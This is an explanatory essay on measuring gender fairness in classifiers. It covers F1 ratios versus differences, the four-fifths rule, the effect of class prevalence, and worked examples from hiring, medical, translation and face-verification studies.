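The computer scientist Indrė Žliobaitė recommends using differences. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) follow that advice in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* because differences stay between −1 and 1, run into division by zero less often, and are easier to interpret.

The first two reasons are sound, though division by zero is a practical worry only when scores are very low or groups very small. Brzezinski and colleagues chose differences and still had to allow for undefined values. They generated every possible way of dividing 56 test cases among the eight cells of two confusion matrices, about 553 million, and some of these give a group's rate a zero denominator. The third reason is more debatable. A gap of 8.7 points in recall is easy to picture as 8.7 more people missed per hundred qualified, but the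 same gap in F1 is hardly more intuitive than a ratio of 0.896.

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) defends ratios for comparing risks, meaning a classifier's average loss on each group, such as its error rate. Suppose one group's error rate is 0.51 and the other's is 0.50. The difference is 0.01 and the ratio is 1.02, a negligible disparity. If the rates are instead 0.02 and 0.01, the difference is still 0.01, but the first group's error rate is twice the second's. Epidemiologists use the same kind of ratio, which they call "relative risk". The paper adds that if a new model reduces both groups' errors by different factors, the difference can shrink while the ratio grows. The shortfalls on GAP followed this pattern between 2018 and 2019.

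This is a good argument for dividing error rates. It does not carry over to dividing high scores, as Than's own numbers show once they are turned into accuracies:

| Error rates | Ratio of error rates | Accuracies | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 1.02 | 0.49 and 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.98 and 0.99 | 0.99 |

The ratio of accuracies puts the second pair slightly closer to equality than the first, the reverse of Than's conclusion. A ratio magnifies disparities in whatever quantity is small. A good classifier makes few errors, so Than's reasoning supports the shortfall ratio, not the F/M F1 ratio. It would support the F/M ratio on a task so hard that both groups' scores are low. Even then, the paper's motivation would apply but its theorems would not, because Than's risks are averages over individual cases and an F1 shortfall isn't.

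Than also concedes that a ratio of risks misleads when both risks are tiny, and proposes a floor, c, for the denominator. The measure divides one group's risk by the other's or by c, whichever is larger. With c = 0.01, error rates of 0.002 and 0.001 give 0.2 instead of 2, so the measure no longer flags the doubling. Rates of 0.10 and 0.001 give 10 instead of 100, which is still high enough to flag. Whoever chooses c has to decide when errors are too rare to matter.

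Another option is to compare both accuracies and error rates. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) uses a "mean ratio", which divides each group's rate by the overall rate. The measure is the lowest value of this ratio across the classifier and one that always gives the opposite answer. Reversing every answer swaps accuracy and error rate, so the measure covers both. For two equally large groups with error rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the overall error rate is 0.015. The accuracy ratios are all within 1% of equality, but the lowest error-rate ratio is 0.01/0.015 = 0.67, so the measure is 0.67. The formula doesn't apply directly to F1, because reversing every answer does not turn F1 into 1 − F1, but computing the shortfall ratio alongside the F/M ratio follows the same idea.

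### The four-fifths rule

The best-known cut-off for a group ratio is 0.8. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) explains that a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the most favored group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact, also called disparate impact, occurs when a practice that looks neutral screens out one group disproportionately. The hiring program selects 40% of women and 46% of men, so its selection-rate ratio is 0.870 and it passes. If it selected 70 women instead of 80, the ratio would be 0.350/0.460 = 0.761 and it would fail.

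The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Labor and Justice Departments, and the Civil Service Commission adopted the Guidelines in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*.

The Guidelines' legal standing is now in doubt. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. On June 9, 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. The federal government's personnel agency, OPM, then removed references to them from its own regulations, effective July 31. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines themselves, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that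 the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

None of this repeals the underlying statute. The law firm Ogletree notes that the EEOC's agenda is a statement of intent and does not change existing law, and NT Lakis expects OPM's rule to have limited practical effect on private employers. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act still protect workers from unfair automated screening. A selection-rate ratio can't show whether a screening device measures what the job requires, which Burrows says is the act's test for any such device.

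Researchers also use the 0.8 threshold outside hiring. Narla applies it to criminal justice, education and lending, but only as a research convention, and points out that US credit law does not adopt it. Narla also mentions a convention for differences, which treats a gap in selection rates below 0.1 as broadly acceptable. The two conventions often conflict, because the ratio rule is stricter when the favored group's rate is below 0.5 and the difference rule is stricter above that. Selection rates of 0.22 and 0.30 pass the difference rule (0.08) but fail the ratio rule (0.73), while rates of 0.75 and 0.90 do the reverse (0.15 and 0.83).

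A cut-off of 0.8 has no basis for F1, because the four-fifths rule concerns who gets selected, while F1 measures how well the selections match the true labels. If the women's F1 is at least 0.80, the F/M ratio can't fall below 0.8, whatever the men's score. A program that was perfect on men and scored 0.80 on women would pass, although all its errors would be on women. All four of the 2018 programs would have passed on GAP, even Heeyoung Lee's, which had a ratio of 0.82.

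### Cut-offs in a study of childhood anxiety

Other cut-offs are no better justified. Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, trained models to predict from a child's clinical notes whether the child would later receive an anxiety diagnosis. They built one model for each of five ages between 5 and 15, and chose the data so that half of the girls and half of the boys had the diagnosis. Their main ratio divides the girls' balanced error rate (the average of the false positive and false negative rates) by the boys'. They treated a ratio above 1.25 as significant bias in the boys' favor and a ratio below 0.85 as significantly better performance for girls.

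Only the model for age 10 crossed a line, with a ratio of 1.33. Its accuracy was 0.57 for girls and 0.67 for boys, which gives a ratio of accuracies of 0.85. With half of each group diagnosed, the balanced error rate is simply 1 minus the accuracy, so these are two descriptions of one result. It fails the cut-off of 1.25 for errors and would pass a cut-off of 0.8 for accuracies. (The study's headline accuracy difference, 0.04, looks milder than either, but it is an average over all five ages. At age 10 the difference was 0.10.)

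The two cut-offs, 0.85 and 1.25, are also asymmetric, since the reciprocal of 1.25 is 0.80. Suppose the balanced error rate is 0.36 for girls and 0.30 for boys. The ratio is 1.20, which counts as acceptable. If the rates are swapped, the ratio is 0.83, and the same disparity counts as significant. Ive and colleagues don't derive either cut-off, and "significant" here does not refer to a statistical test.

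A fixed cutoff can also make a small change look decisive. When Ive and colleagues removed the least informative fifth of the sentences from the training notes and retrained the model for age 10, its ratio fell from 1.33 to 1.24, which they describe as acceptable, but the accuracy gap narrowed only from 0.10 to 0.08. The original models for ages 5 and 15 had ratios of 1.04 and 1.15, well within the limits, yet they had the largest gaps in missed diagnoses, with false negative rates 0.13 higher for girls than for boys.

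## How does class balance move the ratio when both groups are treated alike?

In the hiring example, 40% of the women and 40% of the men were qualified. If those shares differ, the F/M F1 ratio moves away from 1 even when the program makes mistakes at the same rates for both groups.

Suppose another program reviews 1,000 women, 100 of them qualified, and 1,000 men, 500 of them qualified. In each group, it passes 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified people.

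| | Women | Men | Women/men |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 400 | |
| False negatives | 20 | 100 | |
| False positives | 90 | 50 | |
| True negatives | 810 | 450 | |
| Recall | 0.800 | 0.800 | 1.00 |
| False positive rate | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.471 | 0.889 | 0.53 |
| F1 | 0.593 | 0.842 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 0.890 | 0.850 | 1.05 |

The program accepts 80% of qualified people and rejects 90% of unqualified people, and these rates are the same for women and men. The F/M F1 ratio is nevertheless 0.70. The accuracy ratio is above 1, because the program is right more often about unqualified people and a larger share of the women are unqualified.

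"Treated alike" here means only that recall and the false positive rate are the same for both groups.

### F1 as a function of prevalence

Call recall t, the false positive rate f and prevalence p. In a group of n people, pn are positive and (1−p)n are negative, so

- TP = tpn
- FN = (1−t)pn
- FP = f(1−p)n

Putting these into F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) cancels the n:

F1 = 2tp / (tp + f(1−p) + p)

Dividing the top and bottom by p shows where prevalence comes in:

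F1 = 2t / (t + 1 + f(1−p)/p)

The last term, f(1−p)/p, is the number of false positives for each actual positive. In the table it is 90/100 = 0.9 for women and 50/500 = 0.1 for men. As positives get rarer, there are more negatives, and so more false positives, for each actual positive. This lowers precision and therefore F1, but doesn't change recall.

| Prevalence | False positives per actual positive | Precision | F1 | F1 divided by F1 at 0.5 |
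|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.889 | 0.842 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.727 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.471 | 0.593 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.075 | 0.137 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 99.9 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.02 |

Baygin and colleagues use the same two rates in a constructed test of 10,000 cases. As they lower prevalence from 0.5 to 0.001, F1 drops from 0.842 to 0.016 while accuracy rises from 0.850 to 0.900. They conclude that differences in such scores between test sets are not enough to show that the models differ. The same caution applies to comparing two groups within one test set.

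As the positive class becomes rarer, F1 falls slowly at first and then steeply. Balayla (2021), in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems*, places the bend where precision plotted against prevalence curves most sharply, at a prevalence of √f/(√t + √f), where t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. For t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, this is 0.26. If both groups have the same t and f and are above the bend, the larger F1 is never more than 1.5 times the smaller one, and never more than 1.16 times for the rates above. If a group's prevalence is below the bend, the ratio of the larger F1 to the smaller has no upper limit.

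Prevalence affects F1 only through false positives, so it hardly matters for a program that makes almost none. With f = 0.001 instead of 0.1, F1 is 0.884 at a prevalence of 0.1 and 0.888 at 0.5, so the ratio is 0.996.

### When positives are rare in both groups

If positives are rare enough, false positives make up nearly all of the denominator, and F1 is roughly 2tp/f. The 2, t and f are the same for both groups and cancel, so the F1 ratio is roughly the ratio of the two prevalences. In the next table, women's prevalence is always half of men's, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1 as before.

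| Women's prevalence | Men's prevalence | Women's F1 | Men's F1 | F/M ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.762 | 0.842 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.593 | 0.727 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.137 | 0.239 | 0.57 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.51 |

The ratio in the last row gives almost no information about the program. "Rare" here means rare compared with the false positive rate f, so a prevalence of 0.01 is rare for a program with f = 0.1 but not for one with f = 0.0001.

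The program mentioned earlier that passes every applicant is an even simpler case. Its recall and false positive rate are both 1, so the formula reduces to F1 = 2p/(1+p). For the 1,000 women and 1,000 men above, this gives F1 scores of 0.182 and 0.667, a ratio of 0.27. The low ratio can't be due to less careful evaluation of women's applications, because the program doesn't evaluate anyone's application.

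### Swapping the positive class

If the company uses the program to find unqualified applicants instead, F1 becomes 1620/1730 = 0.936 for women and 900/1050 = 0.857 for men. The F/M ratio rises from 0.70 to 1.09.

Swapping which class counts as positive can change which group has the higher F1, as in the earlier example where error rates differed between women and men. When error rates are equal but prevalence differs, the swap always changes which group scores higher, as long as the program makes both kinds of mistake. This is because F1 rises with the prevalence of the positive class, and the group with a smaller share of qualified people has a larger share of unqualified people.

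How much F1 changes when the other class is treated as positive depends on how imbalanced the classes are. In the example from Baygin and colleagues, which had 40 true positives, 10 false negatives, 20 false positives and 930 true negatives, switching the positive class raised F1 from 0.727 to 0.984. The classifier made the same 30 errors in both cases, but they lower F1 much more when set against 40 correct predictions than against 930.

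### Choosing between two classifiers

Prevalence can also change which of two classifiers looks better. In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) plot the F1 of two classifiers against prevalence, and the curves cross. Brabec and colleagues warn that a researcher could pick the prevalence at which a favored method scores higher, and they recommend publishing the whole curve instead of a single score.

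*Balanced Accuracy* reports real counts that follow this pattern. The paper compares two graders that check language models' answers for violations, using 1,000 answers, 83 of which were violations. The last two rows below are calculated from its counts.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.759 | 0.566 |
| False positive rate | 0.145 | 0.075 |
| F1 at the actual prevalence, 0.083 | 0.452 | 0.472 |
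| F1 if prevalence were 0.5 | 0.797 | 0.690 |
| First F1 divided by second | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Grader B has the higher F1 when violations are rare, and grader A when they are common. The last row shows the group ratio each grader would get if it treated both groups identically but the prevalence of violations was 0.083 in one and 0.5 in the other. Both graders are equally even-handed, but B has the better ratio, 0.68, because it produces fewer false positives. Someone who picked B for that ratio would get a grader that finds only 57% of the violations in each group, compared with 76% for A.

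### The Poznan study

Brzezinski and colleagues studied how class balance affects six fairness measures. The measures are the differences between two groups in accuracy, selection rate, recall, false positive rate, precision, and the share of negative predictions that are correct.

The first part of the study uses no data. The researchers calculated the six differences for each of the 553,270,671 possible pairs of confusion matrices described earlier, where each pair has 56 cases in total. They chose 56 partly because the results had to fit in 32 GB of memory. They then compared the spread of the differences at different group sizes and at class balances from 2 positives in 56 to 54 in 56.

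The differences in accuracy and selection rate were the most stable, with the two groups exactly equal in about the same share of matrices at every class balance. For recall, exact equality became much more common when there were few positives. With only one positive in each group, for example, recall is either 0 or 1, so the difference can only be −1, 0 or 1. The same happened to the false positive rate when there were few negatives. The two measures based on predictions, including precision, were the least stable, and their values also became lopsided when one group was larger than the other.

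For these results, the researchers treated every matrix as equally likely, including those of classifiers that are wrong most of the time. They call this a strong assumption and note that such a small total may also exaggerate how often the groups come out exactly equal.

The second part uses records of real people from the Adult dataset, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers drew samples of about 1,100 people, half of them women, with prevalence set at 15 levels from 0.01 to 0.99. They trained six common kinds of classifier on two thirds of each sample and tested them on the rest, 50 times per level. The classifiers were nearest neighbors, naive Bayes, a decision tree, logistic regression, a random forest and a small neural network.

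The pattern was similar. Gaps in accuracy and selection rate varied least, gaps in recall became erratic when high earners were rare, and gaps in precision were even more erratic. At a prevalence of 0.01, a test set contained only about four high earners, roughly two women and two men. Changing the proportion of women made much less difference.

The study did not compare the groups' F1 scores. It also gave women and men the same prevalence whenever it varied class balance, so it couldn't detect the effect in the hiring table above, which needs unequal prevalence. But F1 is made of recall and precision, and the gaps in both became unreliable when positives were few. It would be surprising if the gap in F1 did better. A ratio of F1 scores would probably do worse, since it divides by a number that is then close to zero. The random forest's overall scores show how close:

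| Prevalence | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| 0.50 | 0.831 | 0.830 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.958 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.995 |

These scores also show a limit of the formula, which assumes fixed error rates. If the random forest had kept the error rates it had at a prevalence of 0.5, its F1 at 0.1 would have been about 0.49. Its actual F1 was 0.40 because recall also fell. The forest had learned from a sample with few high earners and predicted a high income much less often. Baygin and colleagues likewise note of their own constructed scenarios that error rates in real data rarely stay fixed when prevalence changes.

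Brzezinski and colleagues conclude that gaps in accuracy and selection rate are the most reliable measures for imbalanced data. These gaps vary least with class balance, but they can be small even when a classifier treats the two groups very differently. Suppose 1% of women and 1% of men are qualified, and a classifier finds every qualified man, no qualified woman, and makes no other mistakes. Its accuracy is 0.99 for women and 1.00 for men, a gap of only 0.01, although the gap in recall is 1, the largest possible.

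### Recomputing F1 at a common prevalence

One remedy is to work out what each group's F1 would be if both had the same prevalence. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019) give a method in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, and suggest using it to compare subpopulations. To move a group from its actual prevalence p to a reference prevalence r, they multiply its false positives by

p(1−r) / (r(1−p))

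For the 1,000 women, moving the share of actual positives from 0.1 to 0.5 gives each false positive a weight of (0.1 × 0.5)/(0.5 × 0.9) = 1/9. The 90 false positives then count as 10, and F1 becomes 160/(160 + 10 + 20) = 0.842, the same as the men's, so the female-to-male ratio is 1.

At a reference of 0.5, the adjusted score is 2t/(t + f + 1), which *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) lists as the "skew-insensitive" version of F1. The adjustment is still in use, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, derives the general version.

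A cruder way to equalize prevalence is to throw away test cases. To bring the women to 0.5, the company could keep all 100 qualified women and a random 100 of the 900 unqualified ones. On average, 10 of those 100 would be false positives, but one draw could easily contain 5 or 15, which would make F1 0.865 or 0.821. Brabec and colleagues tested this method with an image classifier that detects agamas, a kind of lizard. Agamas made up 1 in 1,000 of the test images, and the researchers discarded other images at random until they made up 1 in 100. They did this 30 times, and the precision-recall curves varied considerably between draws, even with 5,000 images in each. Brabec and colleagues recommend keeping all the data and adjusting for prevalence with a formula.

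The hard part is choosing the reference. If the two groups have the same error rates, any reference gives a ratio of 1. If they don't, the choice can decide which group is ahead. Suppose a program has these rates:

| | Women | Men | Women/men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.00 |
| F1 at a prevalence of 0.5 | 0.857 | 0.800 | 1.07 |
| F1 at a prevalence of 0.1 | 0.486 | 0.651 | 0.75 |

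Brabec and colleagues found that the curves of two classifiers can cross in the same way as the curves of these two groups. The program passes women more readily than men, which raises F1 when qualified people are common and lowers it when they are rare. For comparing groups, Siblini and colleagues suggest using the average of the groups' prevalences as the reference. That is more sensible than 0.5 if positives are rare in every group, because a score at 0.5 would then describe a population that doesn't exist. Publishing the ratio at two or three references would show whether the choice of reference matters.

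### Balanced accuracy and separate error rates

Balanced accuracy doesn't require choosing a reference. It is the average of recall and the share of negatives correctly rejected, (t + 1 − f)/2. In the first table of this section it is 0.850 for both women and men, and it stays the same if the positive class is swapped. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) defines "prevalence invariance" as a score staying the same when class frequencies change but the mix of errors within each class doesn't. Balanced accuracy has this property, but precision, F1 and macro-F1 don't. Opitz also shows that balanced accuracy equals the accuracy a classifier would have if all classes were equally common.

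Balanced accuracy can be high even when most of a program's positive predictions are wrong. A program with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 has a balanced accuracy of 0.875. But in one of Baygin and colleagues' scenarios, where 1% of cases are positive, it produces 495 false positives and 80 true positives, so its precision is 0.139 and its F1 is 0.237. Siblini and colleagues note that people adopted precision-based scores for problems such as fraud detection because false alarms waste investigators' time.

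Balanced accuracy also makes a poor ratio. Guessing scores 0.5, so the ratio must lie between 0.5 and 2 for any classifier that beats guessing on both groups. If the scores are 0.60 for women and 0.80 for men, the ratio is 0.75. On Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate, guessing scores 0. *Balanced Accuracy* points out that the two scores always rank classifiers in the same order, but in this example J is 0.20 for women and 0.60 for men, a ratio of 0.33.

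The simplest remedy is to report recall and the false positive rate separately for each group. *Balanced Accuracy* objects that the two numbers can favor different classifiers, which makes it hard to choose one. That objection is fair when choosing among many classifiers but weaker when comparing groups, because readers then need to know about the conflict. No single score can show, for example, that women in the last table get through more often than men both when they should and when they shouldn't.

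Separate rates can also depend on prevalence. Barr and colleagues describe a predictor of reoffending that labels "professional" criminals high-risk and "amateurs" low-risk. In a group where 83% reoffend, its false positive rate is 53% and it misses 1% of reoffenders. In a group where 17% reoffend, its false positive rate is 1% and it misses 53% of reoffenders. These figures fit a population where about 90% of professionals and 10% of amateurs reoffend in both groups. The predictor applies the same rule to both groups and its labels are equally reliable in each, yet recall is 0.99 in the first group and 0.47 in the second because the first consists mostly of professionals.

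In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) work out when to expect equal error rates. Of the simple situations they analyze, only one guarantees equal error rates when prevalence differs between the groups. In that situation, qualified women look just like qualified men in the data, unqualified women look just like unqualified men, and the program does not use gender. In the other situations, even the best possible predictor can have different error rates for the two groups.

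Adjusting for prevalence removes its arithmetic effect on F1, but any remaining gap could come from other differences between the groups rather than from a badly built classifier. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting adjusted comparisons alongside the ordinary group scores.

### Lower precision as a real cost

All these remedies remove the effect of prevalence as if it were a nuisance, but lower precision harms people in the low-prevalence group. In the first table, 90 of the 170 women on the shortlist are unqualified (53%), compared with 50 of the 450 men (11%). An interviewer who noticed this would have reason to trust the program less when it recommended a woman, which would hurt the 80 qualified women on the list. If the program were a medical test, 90 in every 1,000 women would go through needless follow-up, compared with 50 in every 1,000 men. A ratio of 1 after adjustment would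 not show these harms.

For these 90 women, the program has the same error rates as for men but lower precision. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains that such measures divide false positives by different totals. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people who are picked, while precision depends on the share of picked people who are unqualified. An unqualified woman is no more likely to be picked than an unqualified man, but a woman who has been picked is more likely to be unqualified than a man who has been picked.

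A program can't remove the second disparity without creating another. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) derives the equation that ties the rates together:

f = p/(1−p) × (1 − precision)/precision × t

If prevalence differs between two groups, an imperfect program can't have the same precision, recall and false positive rate for both. To give women the men's precision of 0.889 while keeping recall at 0.8, the program would have to lower the women's false positive rate from 0.100 to 0.011. The F/M F1 ratio would then be 1, but an unqualified man would be nine times as likely to pass as an unqualified woman.

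Which disparity matters more depends on what the program is for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that missed cases may matter most in a screening test that only leads to a second look, while false positives matter most in detention decisions, because each one detains someone who would not have offended. On that view, a hiring program that only decides who gets an interview is closer to the screening test, so recall deserves more attention than F1.

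The reply also holds only if the test set has the same prevalence as the population where the program will be used. If 10% of women in the test set are qualified because 10% of real female applicants are, the low precision will occur in practice. But if the company happened to test on an unusual batch of women, the low precision is due to that batch, and the adjusted score is a better guide to how the program will perform.

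In GAP, the prevalence comes from how the researchers built the corpus. Of its 8,908 pronoun-name pairs, 3,964 are positive, a prevalence of 0.445. If the prevalence were 0.42 in the feminine half, it would be 0.47 in the masculine half. A program with a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.2 on both halves would then have an F/M ratio of 0.97. The four programs from 2018 had ratios between 0.82 and 0.92, so prevalence alone could explain their gaps only if the imbalance were considerably larger.

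## What can a ratio near 1 hide?

Equal F1 scores can come from very different mistakes. Suppose a program screens 300 women and 300 men for a disease.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 100 | 100 |
| False negatives | 0 | 50 |
| False positives | 50 | 0 |
| True negatives | 150 | 150 |
| Recall | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Precision | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| F1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

F1 is 200/250 = 0.8 for both women and men, so the F/M F1 ratio is exactly 1. Yet the program finds every woman who is ill and gives 50 healthy women false alarms, while it misses a third of the men who are ill and gives no healthy men false alarms.

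The differences between the groups' errors cancel out because F1 adds false positives and false negatives together. Accuracy and macro-F1 miss the problem for the same reason. Accuracy is 250/300 = 0.833 in both groups. F1 with "healthy" as the positive class is 300/350 = 0.857 in both, so macro-F1 is equal too. Recall and precision reveal the problem, and so does the selection rate, because the program flags half of the women and a third of the men.

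The cancellation doesn't depend on the difference in prevalence between the groups in this example. If 150 of the women were ill and the program found them all with 75 false alarms, the women's F1 would still be 300/375 = 0.8.

How much this matters depends on how much harm each error does. If a missed illness is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the women's errors add up to 50 units of harm and the men's to 500. Misses can also matter more in hiring. Orgad and Belinkov suggest that in a CV filter, a gap in false positive rates might be more acceptable than a gap in recall, because a gap in recall means the filter rejects a larger share of one gender's valid candidates.

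### Opposite errors in two medical studies

Something similar happened in a study of pneumonia detection by Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*. They tested a neural network on 1,000 chest X-rays, with 250 ill and 250 healthy patients of each sex. Then they retrained it with two methods meant to reduce bias. One balanced the groups in the training samples, and the other, adversarial debiasing, penalized the network when a second model could predict the patient's sex from it. The F1 scores below are calculated from their counts.

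| | Women, before | Men, before | Women, after | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pneumonias | 50 | 45 | 49 | 35 |
| False alarms | 73 | 55 | 69 | 63 |
| F1 | 0.765 | 0.804 | 0.773 | 0.814 |

The F/M ratio is 0.95 both before and after retraining, but it hides a change in the network's errors. Before retraining, women had 18 more false alarms than men and 5 more missed pneumonias. Afterward, they had 6 more false alarms and 14 more missed pneumonias. The retrained network found ten more of the ill men but only one more of the ill women. Chance may explain part of this shift, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap in recall after retraining runs from −0.6 to 12.2 points.

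In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024) rebuilt published models on the records of 299 heart-failure patients and ran 16 experiments, varying the training data and input variables. The false negative rate was significantly higher for women in 13 experiments, by 3 to 18 percentage points. The false positive rate was significantly higher for men in 13 experiments, though by less. These two disparities would at least partly offset each other in an F1 ratio. Straw and colleagues also read 60 published papers on such models in full, and only three pointed out sex differences in performance.

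### Gains in one class, losses in another

When a classifier chooses among several classes, developers often average the F1 scores of all the classes, and then whole classes can cancel. Suppose a program that recognizes emotions in speech has these scores:

| | Women's F1 | Men's F1 | Women/men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Neutral | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

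In *Emo-bias*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) found nearly this pattern in real models. They trained 96 emotion recognizers on six speech collections, using 15 pretrained speech models and one older method of representing sound. On a collection of Mandarin podcasts, F1 for "happy" was about 29 points higher for women, and F1 for "neutral" was about 25 points higher for men. Overall macro-F1 differed by only a few points between women and men.

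Their main measure avoids the cancellation by taking the absolute difference between the women's and men's F1 for each emotion, then averaging these differences. This gives 0.30 instead of 0 for the table above, and between 8.4 and 11.3 points for the 15 pretrained models on the Mandarin podcasts.

Once the signs are dropped, the average no longer shows which group is ahead, and random differences can only raise it. It can also make a bad classifier look good. The older sound representation had the smallest average gap, 2.7 points across the six collections, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its low accuracy and recall.

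An average over occupations can also hide gaps, because those that favor women offset those that favor men. Orgad and Belinkov tested a classifier that assigns short biographies to one of 28 occupations. The larger the share of women in an occupation's training examples, the more the gap in recall favored women, with a correlation of 0.78. Recall therefore tended to be higher for women in occupations like nursing and for men in occupations like surgery. Ignoring direction, the gaps added up to 2.35, an average of about 8 percentage points per occupation.

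### Equal F1 and strong stereotypes

Cancellation can also happen inside a single score. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a test of 3,888 English sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". "Her" refers to the doctor, so a correct Spanish translation must use the feminine "la doctora". Half of the sentences with a man or a woman in the key role fit an occupational stereotype, and half go against it.

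For Microsoft Translator's German output in 2019, the masculine and feminine F1 scores differed by 0.0 points, which means an F/M ratio of 1.00. But the system did 30.2 points better on the stereotypical sentences than on the others. Women lost ground as doctors and gained it as nurses, men did the reverse, and the two effects canceled. (Stanovsky and colleagues describe both gaps as F1 gaps, but Kappl (2025), in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, points out that their code computes the second from accuracy.)

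Kappl repeated the exercise with 288 German sentences and newer systems. Microsoft's translations into Hebrew had an F1 gap of only 1.9 points but a stereotype gap of 20.9. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, did better on the same language pair, with an F1 gap of 1.5 points in women's favor and a stereotype gap of 5.4.

A stereotype gap near zero can also hide bias. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) explains that a system that uses masculine forms for nearly everybody gets about half of the stereotypical sentences right and about half of the others, so its stereotype gap is close to zero. The F/M ratio would reveal this bias because the system's F1 on women would also be close to zero.

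The two measures are only loosely related. Across the speech-translation systems in *Hearing to Translate* (2025), their correlation was 0.54, so either one accounts for less than a third of the variation in the other. It is safer to split the results by both gender and stereotype, as *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) does. In that paper, Llama 2, an older open model, used the right gender for 90.2% of men and 39.5% of women in stereotypical roles, and for 70.2% of men and 9.9% of women in roles that go against the stereotype.

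### How far do fairness metrics disagree?

These cases suggest that a model can look fair by one metric and unfair by another. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tried to measure the size of such disagreements in face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A model gives each pair a similarity score and classifies it as a match if the score is above a threshold.

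Alsayed compared accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate across four groups of people, and summarized the conflict in a "Fairness Disagreement Index":

1. Rescale each metric so that the group with the lowest value gets 0 and the group with the highest gets 1.
2. For each pair of metrics, average the difference between the rescaled values over the groups.
3. Do the same with the groups' ranks.
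4. Average the results of steps 2 and 3, and then average over all pairs of metrics.

An index of 0 means complete agreement. For FaceNet, a face-recognition model, the index fell only from 1.14 to 1.10 as the threshold rose from 0.20 to 0.28. For a second model, ArcFace, it ranged from 1.05 to 0.99. Alsayed concludes that the disagreement is substantial and doesn't depend on the model. At higher thresholds, the gap between groups in false positive rates approached 0, while the gap in false negative rates approached 1.

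This is weak evidence about demographic fairness. The photographs had no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names (A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z). The numbers also have problems. Here are the results for the four groups at one threshold:

| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| G–L | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
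| M–R | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| S–Z | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Accuracy always lies between the share of negatives and the share of positives that the model classifies correctly. For the first group, that range is 0.95 to 0.97, so the accuracy cannot be 0.90.

All three metrics agree on the order of the groups, with A–F best and S–Z worst, but the index as defined still comes to 0.91 for this table. This is because high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad, so ranking the groups from highest to lowest value puts them in opposite orders. If accuracy is first converted to an error rate, the index drops to 0.02. The formula doesn't include that step, so much of the reported disagreement may be an artifact. The result at high thresholds is also partly automatic, because a strict system accepts few pairs and therefore makes few false matches for any group.

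Orgad and Belinkov scored the same occupation classifier on the original test biographies and on a version where they had discarded examples until every occupation had equal numbers of women and men. One metric, which measures whether predictions depend on gender once the true occupation is known, fell from 2.27 to 0.35, a large improvement. Another, which measures whether a predicted occupation is equally reliable for women and men, rose from 1.94 to 9.15, a large deterioration. Researchers who reported only one of these metrics could therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on which one they chose.

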